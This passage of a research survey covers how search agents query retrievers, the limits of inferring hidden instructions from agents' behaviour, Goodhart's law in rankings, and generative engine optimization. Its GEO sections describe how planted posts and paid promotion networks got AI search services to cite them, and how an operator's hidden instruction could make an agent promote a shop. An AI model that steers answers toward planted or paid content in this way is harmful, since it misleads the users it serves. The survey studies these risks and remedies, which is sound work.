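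## Records of agents searching in use

Most of the experiments so far took their questions from benchmarks. Search logs record each query and when it arrived, so they can show which queries retrievers receive outside benchmarks. Developers may also want to train retrievers on these logs.

### Real use and benchmark runs

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research on agents. Outside programs sent the requests between June and December 2025, and a bi-encoder retrieved the results from fixed copies of the web.

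The logs don't contain the users' requests or the agents' prompts, so it's unclear what these programs were doing. Ning and colleagues compared a million of the queries with four benchmarks and found close matches for fewer than 0.4%. But HotpotQA, which developers often use to train search agents, was not one of the four. One of the paper's examples goes from "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" to "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels", which looks a lot like a HotpotQA question. The searches came from only 558 internet addresses, about 26,000 per address. A good part of this traffic could be experiments and training runs, although an address can belong to a company with many customers.

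For *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded three small agents, two of them versions of Search-R1, working on about 205,000 questions from HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Researchy Questions (a set of open-ended questions). The records cover only benchmark runs, not real use, but they show which question led to each sub-query.

### How agents' searches differ from people's

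In the table, the first two rows come from Ning and colleagues and the last two from Pezzuti and colleagues.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with only one query | 48% | 78% |
| Average queries per session | at most 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Exact repeats within a session | 5% | 12% |
| Queries with spelling mistakes | 5% | about 16% |

The session figures for people come from studies published in 1999 and 2014, and people's habits have changed since then. DeepResearchGym doesn't record which queries belong to the same session, so Ning and colleagues reconstructed the agents' sessions by training a classifier to group queries from the same address by meaning. If an agent splits a task into very different sub-queries, the classifier may count them as several sessions.

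In agent sessions with several queries, 89% of the gaps between queries were shorter than a minute, and the median fact-finding session took 40 seconds. More than 90% of these sessions had ten queries or fewer, but some agents fail to stop when they should. In the benchmark runs, the smallest Search-R1 model searched up to 186 times for a single question, whereas unsatisfied people typically give up after two or three reformulations.

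A long search session isn't necessarily thorough. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares newer agents on BrowseComp-Plus. The weakest, gpt-oss-120b, searched the most, with 31.8 rounds per question, while the strongest, GLM 5.1, used 10.6. Weaker agents may simply need more attempts, so this doesn't mean that extra searching hurts.

Agents' queries tend to be shorter than the ones people type into AI research tools. Fact-finding queries to DeepResearchGym averaged 7.6 words and analytical ones 12.7. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied two tools from the Allen Institute for AI in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*. People typed an average of 17 words into PaperFinder, which lists papers, and 37 into ScholarQA, which writes reports. They typed about five into the institute's ordinary academic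 search engine.

Whether those extra words reach a retriever depends on the agent. In the benchmark runs, HotpotQA questions averaged 15.7 words, while the larger Search-R1 model's sub-queries averaged about 8.4. Much of this shortening is sensible, because the agent is splitting a question into steps, but it can also remove a detail such as "I'm moving abroad".

The two studies seem to disagree about repetition because they define it differently. Pezzuti and colleagues counted exact repeats, while Ning and colleagues had a language model label near-duplicates, such as "Handi-Snacks parent company" followed by "Who owns Handi-Snacks". By that definition, 32% of the steps in multi-query sessions were repeats. Another 37% moved to a different aspect of the topic, 22% narrowed the query, and only 9% broadened it. An agent that misreads a request at the start may therefore keep refining the wrong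 query.

Near-duplicate queries mostly return the same documents, with an overlap of 78%. In fact-finding sessions, repeats became more common as the search went on, reaching 43% by the ninth step.

Search results also seem to influence what agents search for next. Ning and colleagues reran the logged queries and found that, on average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in documents from earlier searches. Some of this overlap is chance, because a long web page contains many common words. But if the gym's policy page mentions an "early termination charge", the agent can use that phrase in its next query. If no result mentions relocation, the agent has to get that word from the user's request.

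Search engines often treat a person's quick rephrasing of a query as a sign that the results were bad, but this inference is less reliable for agents. Pezzuti and colleagues found that small agents rephrased queries in nearly the same pattern whether they used BM25 alone or BM25 with a reranker. Such agents may rephrase regardless of what the retriever returns.

### The identification problem

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that an agent's behaviour can't reveal whose intent is behind it. Their example is a post on a social network for agents, but they mean the argument to apply wherever people can give agents private instructions. It goes as follows:

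1. Each post p has a hidden value z. It is 0 if the agent's own reasoning produced the post and 1 if a person directed it.
2. An outside observer sees the post's text, time, community, votes and replies, but not the agent's instructions.
3. For any post that an agent could produce by itself, a person could have written an instruction that leads to exactly the same post, such as to write about a certain topic in a certain style at a certain time.
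4. Both values of z therefore fit everything the observer can see, so the observer can't determine z.

Real instructions range from "be helpful" to a text the agent must copy word for word. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider only these two extremes, because an observer who can't tell them apart couldn't make finer distinctions either.

Suppose the gym user's agent opens the shop's page about home exercise equipment. The user may have asked for a way to exercise at home, or the agent may have decided the page would help. Or the company that runs the agent may have a deal with the shop and have given the agent a hidden instruction to promote it. The log entry is the same in all three cases, so a retriever trained on which pages agents open would learn that the shop's page is relevant to cancelling a gym membership, even if only the shop's owner wanted it there.

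The argument rules out certainty about a hidden instruction, but an agent's searches can still provide evidence of one. Suppose agents with such an instruction open the shop's page in half of their searches and other agents do so in 1%. Seeing an agent open the page then multiplies the odds of a hidden instruction by 50. However, estimating those two rates requires examples where the instructions are known.

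Zerhoudi and colleagues discuss some cases in which an observer can learn more, such as a very fast reaction to an unexpected event. If an agent posts about the event before a person could have written and sent an instruction, the agent probably acted on its own. A slow reaction is not evidence either way. A fast reaction rules out only instructions written after the event, since the operator could have told the agent weeks earlier to comment on any news about gyms.

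If a platform publishes its agents' instructions, observers can explain some of the agents' behaviour. A company that provides only the search tool has the most difficulty explaining agents' searches. The company that runs the agent has its instructions and usually the user's message, although neither fully explains why the agent chose a particular page.

Observers can also compare large groups of agents without classifying any individual. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n independent agents is likely to be from the true value. For a quantity between 0 and 1,

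probability of an error of at least ε ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 18,750 agents, the probability of being off by one percentage point or more is at most 4.7%. But this assumes that the agents are independent, and one person can run hundreds of them with the same instructions. Those instructions can steer thousands of searches in the same direction, which rarely happens when people search on someone else's instructions, and the resulting errors don't average out.

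### What the Moltbook data show

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the site's first 12 days, January 28 to February 8, 2026.

The researchers couldn't sort the agents by whether a person was directing them, so they gave each one a validation score based on its reputation on the site, verified email address, link to its owner's account, followers, and ratio of comments to posts. The top 40% became the high-validation group and the bottom 40% the low-validation group.

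They then trained a click model, which search engines use to estimate how appealing a result is after allowing for its position on the page. Moltbook has no search clicks, so the model learned from upvotes. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. When low-validation agents had replaced enough high-validation ones to make up half the training data, AUC had fallen from 0.640 to 0.586, a loss of almost 40% of the model's advantage over guessing.

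This shows that the mix of agents in the training data can matter a lot. It doesn't show that hidden instructions caused the drop, because the two groups differ in validation, and either could contain agents that people direct closely. An upvote on a social site also differs considerably from a click in a search, where the agent needs something that the page may or may not provide.

These upvotes may not even express approval. In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues examined 1.3 million Moltbook posts and the site's instructions, which agents download and follow every 30 minutes by default. Agents largely ignored soft advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in the site's checklist. The researchers could discover this only because the checklist was public. Post length had almost no correlation with upvotes (0.063). A model trained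 on these votes would partly learn what was on the checklist.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, is more optimistic about identifying who directs an agent. Agents that follow a schedule should post at regular intervals, while human intervention makes the intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average. Among agents with enough posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced.

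However, *Form Without Function* treats irregular timing as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of the study, 99 were irregular, with bursts far too fast for a person. That analysis counted comments as well as posts, so each interpretation could be right for some agents. If so, we can't tell from irregular timing alone whether a person was involved.

Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first, but elsewhere writes that scheduled agents resumed before people did. Regular timing is also weak evidence of independence, because a person can dictate a post and schedule it for every four hours.

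### Was the user satisfied?

If behaviour doesn't reveal what users wanted, the alternative is to ask them. No public log of a deployed system seems to record whether people were satisfied with what an agent retrieved for them. The DeepResearchGym logs don't include satisfaction, correct answers or whether tasks were completed.

The data from Haddad and colleagues come fairly close. They released 258,935 queries that people typed into PaperFinder and ScholarQA, along with the papers PaperFinder showed and the links people clicked. The released files don't include ratings, and users had given a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of the results. The researchers used clicks as their measure of success, partly because ratings were so rare and partly because people who clicked were more likely to come back.

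Clicks are a questionable measure of relevance when a tool summarizes what it finds. PaperFinder users clicked 24% less on their fourth query than on their first, apparently because they learned to get what they needed from the summaries. A developer who looked only at clicks would conclude that the tool was getting worse for these users.

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports how users of a commercial search engine rated its AI overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. About 5,400 users rated overviews for 6,589 queries on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper compares these ratings with automatic quality scores from three evaluation tools. Scores for context relevance, which are meant to measure how well the retrieved text fits the query, had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.10 with users' ratings. Scores for answer relevance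 had higher correlations, from 0.23 to 0.32.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a standard relevance score can be only weakly related to satisfaction. But the automatic scores may just be poor measures of relevance, and people who respond to a pop-up questionnaire may not be typical users. They also rated the overview, so a bad rating could be due to the writing rather than the retrieved documents.

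The best predictions, with a correlation of 0.46, came from a language model that also received records of what users did, such as which results they opened. Such records need interpretation even when the users are people. Someone who spends a long time on a web page after reading an overview may be looking for something the overview left out, or may have become curious about a related subject.

Companies often rely on users' behaviour instead of asking for their opinions. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports a test on 1% of Baidu's search traffic, in which a new AI search system reduced the rate at which people changed their queries by 1.45% and increased daily users by 1.85%. Companies can also ask users directly. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares versions of a software agent by user satisfaction and finds a difference of about 6% between two Claude models.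 No similar study of retrieval seems to be public.

Without such data, we don't know how often users of agents would have preferred different documents, or whether retrievers trained on agents' behaviour serve them better. A useful record would contain the user's request, the agent's sub-queries, the documents it retrieved and the user's verdict. It would also need a later check on the outcome, since a satisfied user may not know what the agent missed.

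## What a mismatch in relevance means for alignment

An agent can try to do exactly what its user wants and still act on the wrong evidence. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe the alignment problem as making an AI system's behaviour fit the values of its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. In the gym example the principal is the user, and the behaviour can go wrong in four steps:

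1. The user mentions the move abroad and asks the agent to cancel the membership without paying a fee.
2. The agent writes the sub-query "gym cancellation policy", which leaves out both the move and the fee.
3. The retriever ranks passages by a standard it learned from annotators, a language model or earlier agents, and returns the top few.
4. The agent reads a policy page that lists a $200 charge and no exceptions. It tells the user that the charge is unavoidable, and the user pays.

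The agent was trying to avoid the fee throughout, so testing its intentions would reveal no problem. The user gets an answer with an accurate citation. The agent and the user both know about the move, but neither knows that the relocation clause exists.

Agents often recover by rephrasing their queries, but they are less likely to try when the first results look complete.

### Goodhart's law in a ranked list

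According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. A retriever's score is a proxy for usefulness, and every search picks the passages with the highest scores. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of the ways this can go wrong:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal don't match perfectly, so the item with the highest score usually owes part of that score to error.
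- Extremal: the proxy follows the goal in ordinary cases but not at extreme values.
- Causal: raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Adding the words "gym cancellation policy" to a page can improve its score without making it more useful.
- Adversarial: somebody exploits the proxy for their own purposes.

The regressional kind is easy to calculate. Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages, and their scores and their true usefulness to one user are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. If both are in standard deviations from the average, then

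usefulness = 0.6 × score + 0.8 × e

where e is a standard normal error that is independent of the score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The passage with the top score therefore has an expected usefulness of 0.6 × 3.24, or about 1.9, while the most useful passage in the collection averages 3.2. The user loses 1.3 standard deviations, although nobody cheated and the score is a decent one.

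*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this kind of mismatch is the easiest to beat, with the advice to "just use Bayes!" For a retriever, that means reading a score of 3.24 as a predicted usefulness of 1.9. The agent then has realistic expectations and might search again. But the correction multiplies every score by 0.6, so the same passage still ranks first.

The table shows what changes the result. The value 0.6 is only an example, and the last two rows add a different kind of error.

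| Passage the agent uses | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|
| Most useful of 1,000 | 3.2 |
| Top score of 1,000 | 1.9 |
| Top score of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Most useful of the top five, if the agent can recognize it | 2.7 |
| Top score of 10,000 | 2.3 |
| Top score of 1,000, with occasional misleading pages | 0.7 |
| Top score of 10,000, with occasional misleading pages | 0.0 |

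An agent that reads five passages and identifies the best one recovers more than half of the loss. This supports the view that a capable agent can make up for a mediocre retriever, as long as it has enough information about the user to identify what is useful.

When errors are normally distributed, a larger collection still improves the top result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this a very weak form of the law. But if extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores can correlate negatively with the goal.

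The last two rows show how a few extreme errors can have that effect, assuming that about one passage in 1,000 has average usefulness but a score of 6, perhaps because it keeps repeating the query. A collection of 1,000 passages contains at least one such passage 63% of the time, and a collection of 10,000 almost always does, so searching more passages makes the top result worse.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome can depend heavily on how the errors relate to the goal. A retriever that underrates exceptions makes its largest errors on the passages that matter most to people in unusual situations. A correlation that averages 0.6 overall could be much lower for these people.

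### Publishers who adapt to the score

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* leaves out adversaries. On the web, publishers can find out what a search system rewards and rewrite their pages to match, which the industry calls generative engine optimization (GEO). *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for the best office chair. The user wants neutral advice and the platform wants to give a good answer, but a retailer wants sales and pays a GEO company to get its chair mentioned.

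The loss in the calculation above would exist even if no publisher knew how the score worked, and better training labels would reduce it. Loss from adaptation appears only after publishers change their documents to suit a system, so a benchmark with a fixed set of documents can't measure it. Publishers could start by writing shorter texts and using the exact names likely to appear in queries, since many retrievers favoured both in the paired-document tests.

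The clearest evidence that AI search services cite planted pages comes from an experiment in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and posted about it through ordinary accounts on public platforms. Eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within seven days. The researchers also paid a generative engine optimization (GEO) company $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The company published 13 posts, and one service cited a post within an hour.

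The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In matched tests, one article on a site that a service often cited outweighed over 20 posts on sites it rarely cited. But no other pages covered the invented concept, so a page about it really was the best match for the query. The experiment doesn't show that a shop could displace the gym's own policy, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that their method can reliably steer arbitrary answers.

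In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same practice at commercial scale. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company and used the accounts that published them to trace a network on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classified as paid promotion. On the video platform Bilibili, the typical account had nine followers, so human readers were probably not the main audience.

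The network also shifted toward articles that rank or recommend products. Their share of the promotions on its main Bilibili accounts grew from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. In 2026, half of these articles had titles that repeated the buyer's search term.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants the kind of question these articles target. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 pages the assistants cited. A broader count puts the share at 20%, but it includes genuine coverage of the same brands. In a larger set of questions, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and leading brands 68%. Clients with more articles were not named more often. The study can't establish whether the articles caused any of these mentions, because some clients are well known anyway.

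Other evidence suggests that optimization often fails. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies. In one benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area brought a significant gain, and gains shrank as more publishers used the same method. In another, rewriting the main text of pages for AI search made them about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results. Martinez found no technique that had a stable, long-term effect across platforms on whether search systems find a page. The experiments by Liu, Hong and colleagues came out later, but they cover days rather than months.

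Susceptibility also varies between models. In *GroundedGEO*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) added unsupported claims that fitted the query to one of five product descriptions, then had language models rank all five. With Qwen2.5-7B, the added claims moved the product up by about a third of a place on average. The effect was marginal with a second model and absent with a third.

Adapting web pages to retrievers can even help users. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a system that learns which content AI search engines favor and rewrites pages to match, and they report that search remained as useful as before. If retrievers ranked passages higher for answering a member's actual question, a gym that wanted visitors would have a reason to put its relocation waiver at the top of the page.

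Even honest competition between publishers can reduce the variety of documents available to retrieve. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), publishers with poor rankings tend to copy the highest-ranked pages, which makes documents more alike. *CSP* (2025) cites a game-theoretic result that the probability ranking principle, which orders documents by their probability of relevance, reduces topic diversity in the long run when publishers compete. In its own simulations, language models acting as publishers reduced diversity more than people had in earlier competitions. The principle may therefore discourage publishers from writing a page that only thirty in a hundred users need.

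### When agent and reranker learn from the same answers

Developers usually keep the retriever fixed while they train a search agent. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, uses a fixed retriever and rewards the agent mainly for how closely its answer overlaps with a stored answer. *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent and a reranker together.

A fixed bi-encoder fetches the candidates, and the reranker chooses which of them the agent reads. The agent is rewarded for how much its answer overlaps with the stored answer. The reranker is rewarded for placing documents that contain the stored answer near the top, and if it does this well enough, it also receives the agent's reward. If none of the candidates contains the stored answer, it receives only the agent's reward. Training the reranker together with a 7B agent raised the average overlap score on seven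 datasets to 56.8%, compared with 55.3% when the reranker stayed fixed.

If the stored answer to a question about early cancellation is "$200", the reranker learns to favour pages that contain that figure, and the agent learns to report it. Training does not reward either of them for finding the relocation clause.

Two components can do more harm when they fail on the same cases than when they fail independently. Suppose the agent doesn't look for exceptions in 20% of cases, the reranker ranks them too low in 20%, and either component can make up for the other's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the user misses the exception in 4% of cases. If both components fail on the same cases, the user misses it in 20%, even though each component's error rate is unchanged.

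The claim that joint training leads to shared failures is an inference from the rewards, not an experimental finding. An overlap score can't test it, because the score counts "$200" as correct even when the user owes nothing. There is also reason to expect the opposite, since the reranker in CoSearch receives the user's original question along with the sub-query and could use details missing from the sub-query.

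Training components separately doesn't guarantee that they'll make independent mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that filling gaps in a widely used copy of Wikipedia improved search agents more than switching between training algorithms did. Components that different teams train on the same incomplete data could miss the same things. A direct test would train one pair of components jointly and another separately on the same questions, then count the failures that the two components in each pair share on questions whose answers depend on the user's situation.

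### The precedent of recommender systems

Companies that run recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for each user, faced a similar problem years ago. A 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues describes how systems that optimized for clicks ended up promoting clickbait. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook began measuring how long people stayed on a page, and many later trained classifiers on examples people had labelled as clickbait.

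Designers usually noticed a problem, found a way to measure it and adjusted the ranking. Stray and colleagues criticize this approach because it catches only problems that designers can see, and each new measure can cause new trouble. For instance, optimizing for time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but encourage addiction. The approach suits agents even less. People notice clickbait and complain about it, but if an agent misses a waiver they have never heard of, they won't know to complain.

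They also observe that many of these problems ease when users express their intent clearly, as search engine users do. An agent's user may express their intent just as clearly, but little of it may reach the retriever.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to pass the user's intent to the retriever, as AgentIR did successfully with the agent's reasoning. This can't help with facts the user never mentioned.

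Before an agent pays a gym's cancellation charge, it could ask whether the user is leaving for a reason that gyms sometimes make exceptions for, such as a move or an illness. If 30 of every 100 people who cancel are moving abroad and the waiver saves each of them $200, asking everyone saves an average of $60 per person. That is easily worth one question, but an agent that asks twenty doesn't save the user much work. Stray and colleagues also suggest asking people afterwards, for example by showing them a summary of the past month and asking how well it matched their goals.

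Developers should check that the answers have an effect. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that controls with no real effect can still make users more satisfied.

Provenance, a record of where evidence came from, addresses planted pages. Xia and colleagues argue that a ranker can't detect invented claims from the text alone, because a true claim and a false one can look equally convincing. Their method compares each claim with separate records, such as certification registries and buyers' reviews, and lowers the page's score:

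new score = old score − λ × unsupported claims / largest number of relevant claims on any candidate page

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. When the researchers supplied correct labels for the claims, pages with unsupported claims reached the top three in 43% of cases instead of 65%. Adding supporting records without changing the text brought the figure back to 65%. But none of the automatic judges they tested could label claims reliably enough. Removing the records behind honest claims also made wrongful demotions much more common, so a small business with few public records could be wrongly demoted.

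A source check also needs to cover who published a page. Tang and colleagues warn that an answer can match its citations perfectly and still repeat planted claims. They recommend treating a coordinated group of pages as one source and checking the publishing account's history. Wen and colleagues want assistants to disclose commercial influence in the answer itself and outsiders to audit it. Google has instead extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

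None of these checks would reveal the missing relocation clause, so somebody also has to check for omissions. Martinez describes measures that split a question into sub-questions and count how many the answer covers. For the gym, the sub-questions might be how to give notice, what the charge is and who is exempt. If no retrieved passage deals with exemptions, the agent should search again before it reports that the charge applies.

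Whoever writes the sub-questions still has to think of exemptions. If the agent's own model writes the sub-questions and judges the coverage, it may make the same omission again, much as a ranker can score too high when a similar model evaluates it. A developer could also rerun a sample of searches with the user's full request and a different retriever, and have people read the results that only the new searches found.

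### Is this misalignment or ordinary error?

One could call these mismatches ordinary errors. In *Beyond Fluency*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) treat badly written queries and poor retrieval as reliability problems, in which a small early mistake can ruin the rest of a long task. They propose checking every step, recording where the first error occurred, and having agents decline to act when they are too uncertain. In the gym case, the first error is the sub-query, and training the agent to care more about the user wouldn't have fixed it.

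But a retriever with the wrong standard keeps failing the same people, those whose situations the annotators couldn't see, and publishers can learn to profit from its mistakes. The word "error" obscures this because it suggests mistakes that fall on everyone about equally. The problem counts as misalignment under the definition at the start of this section, which concerns the behaviour of the whole system, but not under one that concerns only the agent's aims. The choice of definition matters in practice because a developer who tests only the agent's aims will not find the problem.

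A retriever computes scores. It has no goals, and it doesn't plan, deceive anyone or resist replacement. A mismatch in relevance is therefore no evidence that an AI system is pursuing its own aims, and it is probably much easier to fix than a system that does. But clickbait is one of the earliest recognized examples of a misaligned recommender, even though a recommender that optimizes for clicks has no goals either. The goals belong to the people who choose the training objective and to the publishers who exploit it.

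A more troubling objection is that fully serving a person's situation requires knowing a lot about them. Stray and colleagues note that a platform might help someone by inferring early that they have a disease, but respect for privacy suggests it shouldn't try. Likewise, a user who mentions a move abroad and a lack of money in a query may reveal more to the search provider than they want to share.

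Sometimes the agent can avoid revealing private facts by searching more broadly. The query "gym cancellation fee exemptions" could find the relocation clause without mentioning the move, and the agent can apply the private facts when it reads the results. This may take more searches, and it won't work when the exemption is too obscure to appear unless the query mentions the move.

A retriever that fits the user too closely could also return one-sided evidence. Someone who hopes to avoid a fee will enjoy reading that others got theirs waived, and a retriever trained on satisfaction ratings might rank those stories above the page about the notice deadline, which the user needs more. Stray and colleagues (2021) call the evidence that recommenders create "filter bubbles" weak, so the size of this risk for agents is unclear. A sensible precaution is to let the user's situation determine which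 questions the agent searches for, but not which answers it gets. The move abroad is a reason to look for exemptions, but the search should be as likely to return conditions that could disqualify the user as it is to return the waiver.
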